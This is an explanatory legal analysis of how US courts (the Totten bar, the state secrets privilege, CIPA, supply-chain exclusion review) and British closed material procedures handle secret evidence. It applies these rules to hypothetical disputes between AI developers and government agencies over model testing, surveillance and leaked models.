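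But the judges were wary of using the bar. They noted that the Supreme Court had applied it only three times and that it was a judge-made rule with "extremely harsh consequences". They told trial courts to examine the government's secrecy claims in detail before dismissing a case on this ground. They ended the men's suit under the state secrets privilege rather than the bar. The privilege lets the government keep particular evidence out of a lawsuit.

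They also thought the bar might apply to only some of the men's claims. A claim that the company had conspired with the CIA required proof of a covert agreement, but a claim that the company should have known what the flights were for did not so obviously require it. An American who sued an AI developer over secret surveillance would face the same choice between alleging an agreement, which might trigger the bar, and alleging carelessness.

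### What official acknowledgment changes

This question arose in *Hepting v. AT&T Corp.* (2006), in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. AT&T customers alleged that the company was helping the NSA monitor millions of Americans' communications without warrants. Mark Klein, a former technician, supplied internal documents and described a secret room at an AT&T building in San Francisco where equipment diverted a copy of internet traffic. The government intervened and asked Judge Vaughn Walker to dismiss the case.

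Walker refused to dismiss the case. He noted that the customers, unlike Lloyd, had never promised to keep a secret. That point carries less weight since Jeppesen, which binds trial judges in California. He relied more on what was already public. President Bush had confirmed on the radio in December 2005 that the NSA was intercepting international communications of people linked to al-Qaeda, and AT&T had said that it helped the government when asked, within the law. Walker thought such a programme could hardly exist without a telephone company's cooperation, and that AT&T's size made it an obvious partner.

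His last step was an inference, since neither the government nor AT&T had confirmed that the company took part. He was stricter about what could count as disclosure, considering only admissions and denials by the government and the telephone companies. He excluded Klein's sworn statement because otherwise an interested person could undo a secret by claiming to know it. He also excluded newspaper reports. *USA Today* had reported that three companies gave the NSA their customers' calling records, then partly retracted the story after two of them denied it.

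Acknowledgment also helps a plaintiff only with the facts the government has acknowledged. The government had neither confirmed nor denied collecting calling records, so Walker analysed that allegation separately from the wiretapping. He distinguished a Virginia case, dismissed two months earlier, in which a man said the CIA had imprisoned and tortured him by mistake. Officials had admitted that the CIA's programme existed but had not revealed how it worked, and the man's claim depended on those details.

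No appeals court decided whether Walker was right about the bar. In 2008, Congress passed a law that gave the telephone companies retroactive immunity, subject to conditions, but did not affect claims against the government. The Ninth Circuit upheld that law in *Hepting v. AT&T Corp* (2011), which covered 33 consolidated cases, and considered no other issue. Congress could give AI developers similar immunity from their customers' lawsuits.

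### An English informer

English judges have reached a similar result without a categorical rule. John Carnduff, a registered police informer, sued the West Midlands Police for "reasonable remuneration" after he gave them information about a heroin dealer. The police seized seven kilograms of heroin but denied that his information had led to the arrests. In *Carnduff v Rock* (2001), the England and Wales Court of Appeal stopped the claim before trial by a majority of two to one.

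Lord Justice Laws based his decision on the terms Carnduff alleged, under which Carnduff's pay depended on the value of his information. To set that pay, a court would have had to examine police methods, compare him with other informers and decide what a competent force would have done with his tips. Laws saw no way to do this fairly without damaging the public interest. He also worried that letting the case proceed would put improper pressure on the parties to settle, much as Rehnquist later worried about graymail.

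Lord Justice Waller disagreed. He doubted that the police had ever meant to make a binding contract, and wanted a judge to decide that question first. But if they had bound themselves "with their eyes open", he thought a court should find some way to try the rest of the case rather than simply release them from their promise.

Even the majority accepted that some informers can sue. In 1997 the Court of Appeal had let an informer's claim go ahead where the alleged price was 10 per cent of the value of any property the police recovered. A court might be able to calculate that without seeing police files. The same reasoning would favour an AI developer with a fixed fee for each model it submits over one whose fee depends on how useful its model was to the intelligence services. The majority also ruled before 2013, when Parliament let ordinary civil courts hear secret evidence in closed hearings,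 so an English judge today has an option that Laws lacked.

### Three kinds of AI agreement

The Totten bar should not apply to testing agreements such as those CAISI signed in May 2026, because the government announced them publicly. If a developer claimed that an official had leaked its unreleased model to a competitor, a court could probably decide the case from access logs and emails.

A court would find it harder to decide whether evaluators had botched a classified cyberattack test. If the judge ruled that the question could not be tried, under *General Dynamics* the court would leave the parties where they stood. No public account mentions payment under these agreements, and a developer that had handed over its model for free would get no compensation.

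**An announced agreement with a secret annex** is a harder case. Outsiders don't know whether any of the Pentagon's eight agreements for classified networks has one. Suppose the published terms forbid domestic surveillance and a classified annex makes an exception. A suit over an unpaid invoice could go ahead, since the government admits the relationship and the annex doesn't affect the bill. A suit over surveillance might fail because the government's defence would depend on the annex. Scalia's reasoning that a court can't decide a claim if secrecy prevents it from hearing the defence came from a case where the contractor's defence was blocked, but I see no reason it would work differently when the government's is.

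The purpose of **an unacknowledged agreement** matters. A developer that secretly adapted a model for a CIA operation would be in Lloyd's position, and a judge would dismiss its suit whatever legal theory it used. A press leak would not help the developer under Walker's approach. The developer could announce the deal itself, but that would break its promise of secrecy and might be a crime.

An unannounced agreement with CAISI for ordinary pre-release testing is different. A company's wish to keep a product launch quiet is a commercial reason for secrecy, while the modern cases protect national security. If the government invoked the bar, a judge who followed Jeppesen would want to examine the reasons for secrecy before applying it.

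### Does the government get to break its promises?

One objection to these rules is that they reward the government for breaking its word. Lloyd's estate recovered nothing despite a finding that he did the work. The Does could appeal only to the agency they accused. The government also decides what to classify and when to claim that a trial would be too dangerous, so it can make a contract unenforceable after the other side has performed. Scalia acknowledged that the A-12 dispute became impossible to try only when the government asserted secrecy, but he did not think this should change the remedy.

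The Court reasoned that the parties had accepted the risk that a court would not hear their dispute. Lloyd must have known that he could never talk about his work. The A-12 companies signed a contract that was classified at one point, to build an aircraft whose design would be a military secret. Scalia added that the government had taken the same risk, and it lost its claim to $1.35 billion. He expected future contractors to protect themselves by negotiating the timing and size of their payments.

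This is a good answer for a large defence contractor that receives regular instalments and has lawyers who read *General Dynamics*. It is weaker for a developer that tests its models with the government for free, because that developer has no payments to reschedule. The developer can still try to keep control of its model, or write the agreement so that a likely dispute could be decided on unclassified facts. The answer does not help outsiders such as AT&T's customers, because they had no part in the agreement.

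The government has a practical reason to keep its promises, since developers may stop cooperating if it doesn't. But secrecy weakens that incentive, because other developers may never hear about a broken promise. In *Tenet*, Justice Stevens, joined by Justice Ginsburg, suggested that because judges made the rule barring these suits, Congress could change it and let people enforce some secret commitments in court, with procedures to protect sensitive information.

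## What happens when the evidence is a state secret?

Even if a lawsuit gets past the Totten bar, the US government can use the state secrets privilege to keep out evidence if disclosing it would endanger national security. The case then continues without that evidence if it can, much as it would if a witness had died. *The State Secrets Privilege* (Elsea and Liu, 2022), a Congressional Research Service report, describes the privilege as a common-law doctrine, meaning that judges made it. Most of the privilege's details come from a dispute over a plane crash.

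### The crash at Waycross

On 6 October 1948, an Air Force B-29 took off to test secret electronic equipment, with four civilian observers on board. An engine caught fire and the plane crashed at Waycross, Georgia, killing six of the nine crew members and three of the observers. The observers' widows sued the United States for negligence and asked for the Air Force's accident report and the statements of the three surviving crew members.

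The Secretary of the Air Force first wrote to the judge that releasing the report would not be in the public interest. He then filed a formal claim of privilege, saying the plane had been on "a highly secret mission". The Air Force's senior lawyer added a sworn statement that disclosure would hamper national security, flying safety and the development of secret equipment. He offered to let the widows question the survivors, at no cost, about anything that wasn't classified.

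The judge ordered the government to show him the documents so that he could decide whether the privilege applied. When the government refused, he treated its negligence as proved and awarded damages. An appeals court agreed with him, but the Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), Chief Justice Vinson set out the steps that judges still follow:

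1. Only the government can claim the privilege. A private party can neither claim it nor waive it.
2. The head of the department that controls the information must make a formal claim, after considering the matter personally.
3. The judge decides whether there is a "reasonable danger" that producing the evidence would expose military matters that should stay secret for the sake of national security.
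4. If the judge is satisfied that there is, the evidence stays out, and the judge should not insist on reading it, even alone in chambers.

The third step is difficult because too much questioning by the judge may expose the secret, but without any, officials could hide whatever they like. Vinson borrowed a compromise from the right against self-incrimination. Witnesses who refuse to answer can't fully explain why without incriminating themselves, so the judge decides from the question and its setting whether an answer could be dangerous. In the same way, Vinson inferred from the purpose of the flight that the accident report probably mentioned the secret equipment.

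The more the other side needs the evidence, the more closely a judge should examine the government's claim of privilege. But even the most compelling need can't defeat the privilege once the judge is satisfied that military secrets are at stake. Vinson thought the widows' need was weak because they had turned down the chance to question the three surviving crew members, and because nothing suggested that the secret equipment had caused the fire. He assumed that the survivors could tell the widows roughly as much about the engine fire as the Air Force's investigators had learned.

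The widows also pointed to criminal cases, in which the government must sometimes choose between revealing its evidence and letting the defendant go. Vinson replied that a prosecutor has a duty to see justice done, but that in a civil suit like this one the government is a defendant and can be sued only on terms it has accepted.

### What the accident report contained

The Air Force declassified the report in the 1990s, and a daughter of one of the dead observers found it online in 2000. It contained evidence of negligence but no secrets, according to ABA Journal's *Problems and Genesis of State Secrets Privilege Detailed in Book*, a notice of Barry Siegel's history of the case. The investigators had found that the plane lacked the heat shields Air Force orders required to reduce the risk of engine fires.

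Survivors and heirs of the victims went back to court and alleged that Air Force officials had lied in their sworn statements. In January 2004 the government denied this and asked a federal court in Philadelphia to dismiss the case (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, 2004). The court dismissed it, and an appeals court affirmed in 2005. The appeals judges thought the officials might have meant to protect the workings of the B-29 in general, not only the equipment on board.

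That may be right, and it would mean that nobody lied. It doesn't justify the Supreme Court's inference, though. A judge who had read the report would have seen that it revealed nothing about the secret equipment, but the Court had told judges not to insist on reading such documents.

Judges have asked for more detail since then. In the 2010 Jeppesen case, about the CIA's secret transfers of prisoners, the Ninth Circuit wanted enough detail to decide for itself whether the privilege applied and how much evidence it covered. Officials now usually file a public statement describing categories of information and a classified statement for the judge.

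### Three ways a claim can end a case

The loss of a document or a witness doesn't automatically end a lawsuit. The Ninth Circuit identified three situations in which a successful claim of privilege does:

- The claimant can't prove its case with the evidence that remains.
- The defendant loses information that would have given it a valid defence.
- Secret and public facts are so entangled that a trial would create an unacceptable risk of disclosure, even if both sides could in theory argue from public evidence alone.

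The court upheld the dismissal of Jeppesen on the third ground, by six votes to five. The CIA's director had claimed the privilege over, among other things, anything that would confirm or deny that Jeppesen or any other private company had helped the agency with secret operations. The majority was willing to assume that the five men might make out a case from public material, including foreign investigations of the transfers. But it thought that once the company had to defend itself, almost any question or objection at trial might reveal a secret.

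The five dissenters thought it was too early to dismiss the case, because Jeppesen had not answered the complaint and no one knew which facts it would dispute. They would have applied the privilege to particular pieces of evidence as the need arose. The majority suggested that the government could voluntarily compensate the plaintiffs or that Congress could investigate, but the plaintiffs could not compel either.

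An American developer that ran a model for an intelligence agency would be in much the same position as Jeppesen. If its customers sued, only the government could claim the state secrets privilege. If the government did so, the developer might avoid having to defend the lawsuit.

### Secrets that everyone knows

The Supreme Court decided two cases about the state secrets privilege on consecutive days in March 2022. In one, Abu Zubaydah, a prisoner at Guantánamo Bay, wanted documents and testimony for a Polish criminal investigation into his treatment at a secret CIA prison. He sought them from James Mitchell and Bruce Jessen, psychologists who had worked for the CIA as contractors and had already spoken publicly about its interrogations. The European Court of Human Rights had found in 2014 that the prison was in Poland, and the Ninth Circuit had concluded that its location was no longer a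 secret.

In *United States v. Zubaydah*, the Supreme Court disagreed. Justice Breyer reasoned that press reports and foreign court findings leave some doubt, which official confirmation would remove. Confirmation would also breach the trust of foreign intelligence services that had cooperated on the understanding that the CIA would stay silent. Mitchell and Jessen had worked so closely with the CIA that their confirmation would amount to the agency's own.

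Six justices voted to dismiss the request. Justice Kagan agreed that the privilege covered the location, but would have let Zubaydah ask about his treatment without mentioning where it happened. Justice Gorsuch, joined by Justice Sotomayor, thought two decades of books, films and official reports had left no secret to protect, and suspected the government mainly wanted to avoid embarrassment.

Employees of AI developers often know what officials have done with a model. Suppose newspapers report that the Pentagon used a model to choose targets, and a court calls the developer's engineers as witnesses. The government could argue that the engineers' answers would confirm the story because they are insiders, and the newspaper reports would not defeat that argument.

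### Does the secret defence have to be a good one?

The next day, the Court decided *FBI v. Fazaga* unanimously. Three Muslim men in Southern California claimed that the FBI had paid an informant, Craig Monteilh, to spy on Muslims because of their religion. The trial judge, Cormac Carney, dismissed most of the case in 2012 because the FBI's defence depended on secret evidence. He wrote that he had read the classified filings "with a skeptical eye", as quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Court Dismisses Case Based on State Secrets Privilege*.

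The Ninth Circuit revived the case. It thought Congress had replaced the privilege in electronic surveillance disputes with private review of the material by a judge. Justice Alito, writing for the Supreme Court, held that Congress had not, because the surveillance law doesn't mention the privilege. The Court did not decide whether Carney had been right to dismiss the case.

When the case came back, the Ninth Circuit accepted that the government had properly claimed the privilege but still thought it was too early to dismiss the case. The government had not shown that losing the evidence would "deprive it of a valid defense", or that continuing the case would create an unacceptable risk. The government asked the Supreme Court to intervene again. It argued that once a judge finds information privileged, the judge must exclude it and can't use it to decide who is right, according to Bloomberg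 Government's *US High Court Tosses Ninth Circuit Ruling in State-Secrets Case* (2026).

The Supreme Court avoided the question. Monteilh had withdrawn his claims about religious targeting and, according to the government, now said he had arranged the lawsuit as revenge for his arrest and imprisonment. On 6 April 2026 the justices threw out the Ninth Circuit's ruling and sent the case back to the trial court "in light of recent factual developments" (quoted in Mealey's, *High Court Sends FBI's State Secrets Privilege Case Back To District Court*, 2026).

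The unanswered question could decide a case about AI surveillance. Suppose customers sue a developer for letting an agency search their conversations, and the government says that a classified order authorised the searches. Under the Ninth Circuit's approach, the judge would read the order in private. If it didn't authorise the searches, losing that invalid defence would be no reason to end the case. Under the government's approach, the judge would find that the order was privileged and relevant, and dismiss the case without deciding whether it authorised the searches.

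The Ninth Circuit's approach stops a defendant from winning with a bad defence that nobody can examine. But the judge partly decides the dispute on evidence the customers never see, and a ruling against the defence might reveal that there was no valid order. Appeals courts disagree about whether judges must test the defence. The appeals court in Washington, DC held in 2007 that a valid defence must be "meritorious and not merely plausible". The Fourth Circuit, which covers Virginia and Maryland, declined in 2021 to make judges apply that test to the government's defence. A developer sued near the Pentagon or the NSA's headquarters would therefore find it easier to get the case dismissed.

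### Disputes between companies

An AI developer is more likely to face this problem when it accuses a competitor or an agency of stealing its technology and the proof is in a classified programme. Few developers will be in the position of a prisoner or a surveillance target.

In *DTM Research v. AT&T*, a small company accused AT&T of stealing its trade secrets in data mining, the automated search of large databases for patterns. AT&T demanded information from the government about similar work, hoping to show that DTM's methods weren't secret, and the government claimed the state secrets privilege. In 2001, the Fourth Circuit blocked AT&T's demand but let the lawsuit continue, since a jury could decide what AT&T had taken from DTM without learning what the government knew.

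The Crater Corporation had a patent on an underwater coupling for fibre-optic cables. According to its complaint, as summarised by the Federal Circuit (2005), Lucent had agreed to keep Crater's information confidential, to use it only for research, and not to produce the coupling until the two companies had finalised a licence. Crater alleged that Lucent made the coupling anyway, passed Crater's secrets to others and never delivered the computer-aided drawings of the technology it had promised Crater.

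Crater sued in May 1998. The following March the government intervened to stop Crater from learning anything about whether the United States made or used the coupling. The Navy said that disclosure could cause "extremely grave damage to national security", according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Navy Sinks Lawsuit with State Secrets Claim* (2005). The trial judge dismissed the remaining claims. The Federal Circuit upheld the privilege but reversed that dismissal, because nobody had yet established exactly what Crater's trade secrets were or what Lucent had promised. According to Mondaq's *State Secrets Privilege Does Not Necessarily Preclude Inquiry*, the privilege does not automatically rule out a trade-secret claim that involves some of the secret work.

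A judge could decide at least one of Crater's complaints, about the missing drawings, mostly from the two companies' own files. The complaint that Lucent had made the coupling would be harder to decide if the only customer was the Navy. An AI developer that lends a model to a defence contractor should write separate promises about confidentiality, permitted use and the return of files, so that it can still enforce some of them if a court cannot try the others.

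*Privilege-Wise and Patent (and Trade Secret) Foolish*, Isaacs and Farley's law-review article on Crater, mainly argues that courts apply the privilege too broadly and that this itself endangers national security. Inventors have less reason to offer useful technology to the military if its contractors can copy it without being held to account.

### When the government is the one accused of copying

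Claims against the government are harder, since its own secret systems are then the main evidence. Zoltek sued in 1996 over the use of its patented carbon-fibre process in military aircraft, including the F-22 fighter. The judge denied Zoltek evidence about how the F-22 was made and held a trial first on whether the patent was valid, because much of that question could be argued from public documents. Twenty years after Zoltek sued, the Federal Circuit approved trying validity first in *Zoltek Corp. v. United States* (2016), but reversed the finding that the patent was invalid.

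Zoltek had also complained that the government was using secrecy as a weapon. The government argued that the patented process was obvious, while its own claim of privilege limited the evidence Zoltek could use to show otherwise. In the U.S. Court of Federal Claims' *Zoltek Corporation v. USA* (2009), the judge found no ground to strike out the defence. He reasoned that the government should not suffer for protecting national security and that Zoltek already had some evidence. He added that Zoltek could remove the threat to its patent by dropping the suit, though he admitted that this option was not very attractive.

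Secrecy hurt the government in the A-12 aircraft dispute because the government was trying to collect money, but helped it in Zoltek's case and in Reynolds, where it was defending itself.

The suit closest to AI ended in the summer of 2026. Lidgett's *Gov't Defeats IP Case By Invoking State Secrets Privilege* (2026) reported on 4 August that the government had defeated a patent and copyright suit over object-identification software. Morgan Lewis' *From Critical Materials to Bid Protests, Contractors Face New Supply Chain* (2026) describes what appears to be the same decision by the Court of Federal Claims. Neither account names the parties, but the claims, dates and subject fit *Geospatial Technology Associates v. United States*.

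Geospatial Technology Associates sued in March 2016, accusing the Army, the Air Force and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, among others, of copying a program called NINJA.pro. Almost five years later, the government still hadn't decided whether to claim the state secrets privilege. A judge gave the government 59 more days, and the company asked her to reconsider, according to the U.S. Court of Federal Claims' *Geospatial Technology Associates, LLC v. United States* (2021).

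By 2024 the argument had narrowed to who wrote the code and when. This mattered because, as Crowell & Moring's *Contractor's Copyright Infringement Claims Raise Issues That "Must be Addressed at Trial"* (2024) explains, the government can't be sued for copying a work that someone prepared using its time, materials or facilities. The company's president, William Basener, had worked at the intelligence agency as a contractor from 2007 to 2008 and again in 2010. The company said that he wrote the important part of the code in July 2009, between the two jobs. The court refused to dismiss the case and prepared for trial.

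If this is the case Morgan Lewis describes, the trial never took place. The privilege covered intelligence capabilities, research, military systems, geospatial data and the functions of software. The court spent years trying to keep the secrets out while saving the rest of the case. It eventually decided that the government could not properly defend itself without them and that a trial would risk revealing them. Both are among the Ninth Circuit's three grounds for dismissal.

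Developers face two risks here. An engineer who works inside an agency may later have trouble proving that code was written elsewhere, so dated records are worth keeping. A suit over how an agency uses a model may also last ten years and end without resolving the dispute, even after a judge has said it needs a trial.

A court can instead wait for secrecy to lift, but that can take just as long. In *Clift v. United States*, a case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut, an inventor sued over an invention that the government had kept secret. In December 1979, a judge postponed the exchange of evidence until the government could safely hand over documents. More than eleven years later, the judge wrote that the court had been waiting for a "deus ex machina".

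The government can use the state secrets privilege to end even a lawsuit between private parties. Victor Restis, a Greek shipowner, sued the American campaign group United Against Nuclear Iran for defamation after it accused him of doing business with Iran. The government intervened and claimed the privilege. Restis's lawyer complained that the group could now "hide behind the U.S. Government" instead of defending its conduct, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Private Lawsuit Jeopardizes State Secrets, US Says*. The government acknowledged that dismissal was harsh, but called it the less harsh remedy for the public. The judge dismissed the suit in 2015, and the secret was never made public.

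### The Justice Department's own limits

In September 2009, Attorney General Eric Holder issued a policy on when the Justice Department would defend a claim of state secrets privilege. Disclosure must threaten significant harm to national defence or foreign relations, and the claim must be no broader than necessary. A committee of senior officials reviews each request, and the Attorney General must approve it personally. The department promised not to use the privilege to hide illegal conduct or administrative error, avoid embarrassment, or restrain competition. If a successful claim stops a court from hearing a credible allegation of wrongdoing, the department is to refer the allegation to an inspector general, an agency's internal watchdog.

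The ban on restraining competition would help an AI company that suspected officials of hiding favouritism towards its rival. But the policy creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so even if it is still in force, it binds only officials who choose to follow it. It is also unclear how much force it still has. *What "National Security" is Not* (anatoledo, 2026), a personal blog hostile to federal agencies, claims that no later Attorney General has formally revoked the policy, but no official source backs this up.

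Two cases from 2025 show how broadly the government is willing to claim the privilege. In March it refused to tell Judge James Boasberg in Washington when planes carrying Venezuelan migrants to El Salvador had taken off and landed, although officials, including Secretary of State Marco Rubio, had already publicised the transfers. Boasberg wanted to know whether officials had disobeyed his order to turn the planes round. In Maryland that spring, Judge Paula Xinis asked what the government had done to bring back Kilmar Abrego Garcia, whom it had deported to El Salvador by mistake. When it claimed the privilege, she complained that it had given hardly any detail in its sworn statements and was in effect asking her to take its word.

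Her complaint was about the third step in Reynolds, where the judge must decide whether disclosure would be dangerous. Officials can't win just by invoking "national security" if the judge insists on an explanation.

### What could qualify in an AI testing dispute

The Commerce secretary would have to consider the matter personally and sign the claim of state secrets privilege, which a CAISI official could not make alone. If the information belonged to another agency, that agency's head would have to do this instead.

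Test questions are a strong candidate for the privilege. A set of questions that measures whether a model can help build a chemical weapon may be a guide to the difficult steps, and anyone who had the questions could train a model to pass. Suppose a developer claims that CAISI scored its model wrongly and that officials then delayed its release. Without the questions and answers, the developer might be unable to prove the error, which is the first of the Ninth Circuit's three situations. The government would add that the developer has its own copy of the model and can run other tests. That argument resembles Vinson's point about the surviving crew and has the same flaw, because other tests wouldn't show what went wrong in this one.

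Weaknesses that testers discover could qualify as state secrets while someone might still exploit them. If a model can find unknown flaws in the software that runs power stations, a list of those flaws would help attackers. The case for secrecy weakens once the developer has fixed the model or the owners have repaired the software. A judge might then allow evidence that a flaw existed and of when officials reported it, but exclude the method that exposed it.

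The state secrets privilege most plausibly covers facts about operational use, such as which agency ran a model, against whom and with what result. These resemble the facts that courts protected in Jeppesen and Zubaydah. A claim that the Pentagon broke a promise not to use a model for surveillance would depend on these facts.

Other evidence should be hard to withhold on this ground:

- The existence and date of an agreement that officials have announced.
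- Invoices, payment records and the number of hours that staff worked.
- Logs that show who downloaded a copy of the model, unless the names or systems are themselves secret.
- Emails in which an official discusses a rival's commercial prospects.
- The developer's trade secrets, which a court can usually protect by restricting who may read them.

Even when evidence is classified, a judge must find a reasonable danger that disclosing it in court would harm national security before excluding it as a state secret. A confidentiality clause isn't enough to exclude evidence either, because parties can promise secrecy about anything. A developer's suit over a leaked model could probably go ahead even if tests of the model were highly classified. The government could redact the test results without losing a defence, unless its defence was that the transfer of the model was part of a secret programme.

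## How can a court hear secret evidence without disclosing it?

A court can keep secret evidence in a case by limiting who sees it. The judge may read it alone, show it to lawyers with security clearance, or give the excluded side a summary. The state secrets privilege removes the evidence altogether. American judges routinely limit access when the secret belongs to a company, and Congress has given them detailed rules for classified evidence in criminal trials. The American rules for classified evidence in civil suits are scattered, while Britain and Canada have written general procedures.

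### Who sees what in an American court

Trade secrets are the easiest secret evidence for a court to handle. The judge issues a protective order, which limits who may read the documents and what they may do with them, and seals the filings so that the public sees only a redacted version. When competitors sue each other, the order often lets outside lawyers and independent experts read the documents but not the companies' own staff. If a rival protested a Pentagon award to OpenAI, its outside lawyers could study OpenAI's proposal and use it in their arguments, but they couldn't show it to the rival's engineers.

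A judge can't simply let a party's lawyers read classified documents, because the executive branch decides who gets a clearance and who needs to see a particular file. Officials sometimes agree to give access, as they did for some of the contractors' team in the A-12 aircraft case. Lawyers for prisoners at Guantánamo Bay have also read classified evidence, on condition that they not discuss it with their clients. In an ordinary civil suit, officials can refuse, and judges have usually been reluctant to overrule them.

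The remaining option is for the judge to read the evidence in camera and ex parte, meaning in private and without the other side seeing it. Judges often do this to decide whether a document is privileged. Using the document to decide who wins is more controversial, but the government allows it in some fields. For example, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs export controls, and its regulation *Judicial review of agency action* allows officials to give a court classified information this way if they relied on it for an export-control decision. If the government used such a decision to take a model off the market, the developer might get a court to hear its constitutional claim but never learn the evidence against it.

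The Federal Judicial Center's *Keeping Government Secrets*, a guide for judges, lists protective orders, ex parte presentation and withholding evidence from the other side among the available protections. It also covers the only statute that gives judges a full set of tools, which applies only to criminal cases.

### Substitution in criminal trials

Congress passed the Classified Information Procedures Act (CIPA) in 1980, partly to stop defendants from escaping prosecution by threatening to reveal secrets at trial. A defendant who expects to use classified information must notify the court and the prosecutors beforehand. The judge then decides, in a closed hearing if necessary, what information is relevant and admissible. Prosecutors can offer to replace admissible classified information with a summary or a written admission of the facts that the information would tend to prove. The judge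 must accept the substitute if it leaves the defendant with substantially the same ability to make a defence.

Suppose prosecutors charge an engineer with copying classified model test results on a certain afternoon. Her alibi is that she was working at a secret site. Prosecutors could admit that she was at a government facility 400 miles away until six o'clock. The jury would learn everything that helps her without anyone having to name the site or describe the work.

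If the judge finds the substitute inadequate and the Attorney General still objects to disclosure, the information stays secret. The judge then normally dismisses the charges, or takes a milder step such as dismissing only some of them or deciding the disputed point against the government.

Under the Act's security procedures, reproduced on the website CustomsMobile, the court holds its closed hearings in a secure location. A classified information security officer must report any actual, attempted or potential breach to the court and the Justice Department.

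A civil judge can ask the government for a summary or an admission but has no comparable way to penalise a refusal, because *Reynolds* lets the government keep evidence secret and still win when it is the defendant in a civil suit.

### Supply-chain exclusions go to one court

Congress did write a procedure for one civil dispute that matters to AI developers. Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, agencies may exclude a supplier whose products endanger government systems. Section 1327 of title 41 of the U.S. Code, *Public Contracts*, gives the supplier 60 days from the notice to challenge that decision in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. That court has exclusive jurisdiction, subject to Supreme Court review, and section 1327 rules out bid protests. Claims under the Contract Disputes Act are an exception.

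The D.C. Circuit must set the exclusion aside if it was arbitrary or unconstitutional, if the agency exceeded its powers or skipped a required step, or if the decision lacks "substantial support" in the evidence. The government files an administrative record containing the information the official relied on. The supplier receives the unclassified, unprivileged parts, with protection for trade secrets.

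Only the judges see the rest, which includes classified information, certain transport-security information, privileged law-enforcement material, the product of foreign-intelligence surveillance, and anything that another law protects. The last category is broad and could cover unclassified internal advice. Congress also exempted these cases from the usual rules that require the government to give notice when it uses intelligence surveillance in court and let the other side ask a judge to exclude it.

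The judges may not release any of this material to the supplier, and it stays under seal even if they cite it in their decision. When the case ends, they return the record and every copy to the government.

The wording favours the government in two ways. First, the court looks for support "in the administrative record taken as a whole or in classified information", which most naturally means that secret evidence alone can justify an exclusion. Second, the section doesn't provide for a cleared lawyer to argue the supplier's side or require officials to produce an unclassified summary, though the judges could ask for one. The government can also still claim its ordinary privileges.

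The procedure has an advantage over the state secrets privilege, though. The judges can read the evidence and decide that it doesn't support the exclusion, whereas under the privilege a judge might dismiss the case without reaching that question.

Anthropic (2026) used this route on 9 March. Hegseth had publicly ordered the supply-chain risk designation on 27 February, and the department sent Anthropic formal notice on 4 March. These rules may lapse, because Congress set the subchapter to expire on 31 December 2033.

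### Britain's closed hearings

Before 2013, a British minister who wanted to keep intelligence out of a civil case had to claim public interest immunity, which, like the American privilege, removes the evidence from the case entirely. When former Guantánamo prisoners sued over the security services' alleged part in their mistreatment, the government said it couldn't defend itself without its secret files. The BBC's *How many times did court doors close?* reports that ministers settled for millions of pounds.

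In *Al Rawi v Security Service* (2011), part of the same litigation, the UK Supreme Court held that judges had no power to create a closed hearing for an ordinary damages claim. Every party has a right to know and test the case against it, and only Parliament can take that right away. Parliament did so in the Justice and Security Act 2013.

Sir Duncan Ouseley, a retired judge who had decided such cases, explains how the Act works in the Ministry of Justice's *Independent report on the operation of closed material procedure* (2022). A closed material procedure requires a declaration that secret evidence may be used in the case. A minister or any party can apply for the declaration, or the court can act on its own initiative. The minister must first have considered claiming public interest immunity. The judge must be satisfied that someone would otherwise have to disclose material that would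 damage national security, and that a declaration serves "the fair and effective administration of justice" in that case. Harm to trade or diplomacy isn't enough, so a developer's commercial secrets would not qualify by themselves.

After making the declaration, the court decides which documents stay secret, and a special advocate plays a large part in that stage. This is a security-cleared lawyer whom the government's senior law officer appoints to represent the interests of the excluded party. The advocate sees the secret evidence, questions witnesses in the closed hearing and can call evidence. But the excluded party isn't the advocate's client in the usual sense, and the two can talk freely only until the advocate receives the secret material. After that, the excluded party can still send messages to the advocate, who may only acknowledge them. To say anything more, the advocate needs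 the court's permission, and the government sees the proposed message first and can object.

Some excluded parties avoid this restriction for a while by having two advocates, one who reads the secret material and another who continues to talk to the excluded party.

The advocate and the government go through the documents and argue over what can safely be disclosed. Often they agree on a gist, a short account that leaves out the sensitive details. If an intelligence report named the agent who saw a particular employee copy a model at a particular laboratory on 4 March, the gist might say that an employee allegedly copied it without permission in early spring. The judge settles any remaining disagreements. If disclosure would damage national security, the judge must let the government withhold the document, however useful it would be to the other side, unless the right to a fair trial requires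 otherwise.

That exception comes from Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights. In *AF (No 3)* (2009), which concerned restrictions on terrorism suspects, the House of Lords held that the person affected must learn enough to give effective instructions about the allegations. If that means revealing a secret, the government must either reveal it or do without the evidence, even if it then loses the case. A company may not get this protection, because British judges have commonly held that the *AF (No 3)* standard doesn't apply under the 2013 Act when the excluded party brought the claim, as a developer suing over a botched test would have.

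At the end, the judge writes an open judgment and a closed one. The government has five days to object if it thinks the open judgment discloses too much.

*Al Rawi* concerned damages claims, and its restrictions are looser in judicial review. In 2018, the Supreme Court allowed judges to consider closed material when reviewing a magistrate's decision to issue a search warrant, although no statute expressly said they could. The High Court has since decided that this inherent power and the 2013 Act can operate together in a judicial review, according to the *Solicitors Journal* report on *Witness IIA126 v Chair of Independent Inquiry relating to Afghanistan*.

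### How well the British procedure has worked

Courts use the procedure rarely but steadily. The Ministry of Justice's *Report on the use of closed material procedure* (2026) records 13 government applications and 16 court declarations in the year to June 2025, with some declarations made on older applications. Courts revoked no declarations, and they gave five closed and six open judgments on the substance of cases. The report lists one of the 13 applications as made by someone other than a Secretary of State, but that applicant was the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, who is also a minister. Eleven of the 13 concerned Afghans who wanted to move to Britain or bring relatives there.

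The same report lists three cases that companies brought under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, which lets ministers block or unwind investments. These cases are the nearest British equivalent to an AI developer's challenge. In FTDI Holding's case, the court made a declaration four days after the minister applied. LetterOne's case took 19 months to go from application to judgment and was on appeal in June 2025. Nexperia's case had been going since at least February 2023, and the report lists no declaration in it. A different kind of case, a wrongful-arrest claim against the Northern Irish police, was dismissed in 2025, nine years after the police first applied.

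Ouseley's review covered the first five years, when there were 54 applications, none in Scotland. He concluded that the Act had met its main aim, because almost all of these cases would otherwise have collapsed or settled. The Act had also helped some claimants. Campaigners against arms sales to Saudi Arabia won in the Court of Appeal in 2019, and he thought they succeeded because the judges could see the closed material. Without it, the court would have presumed that the government had acted properly.

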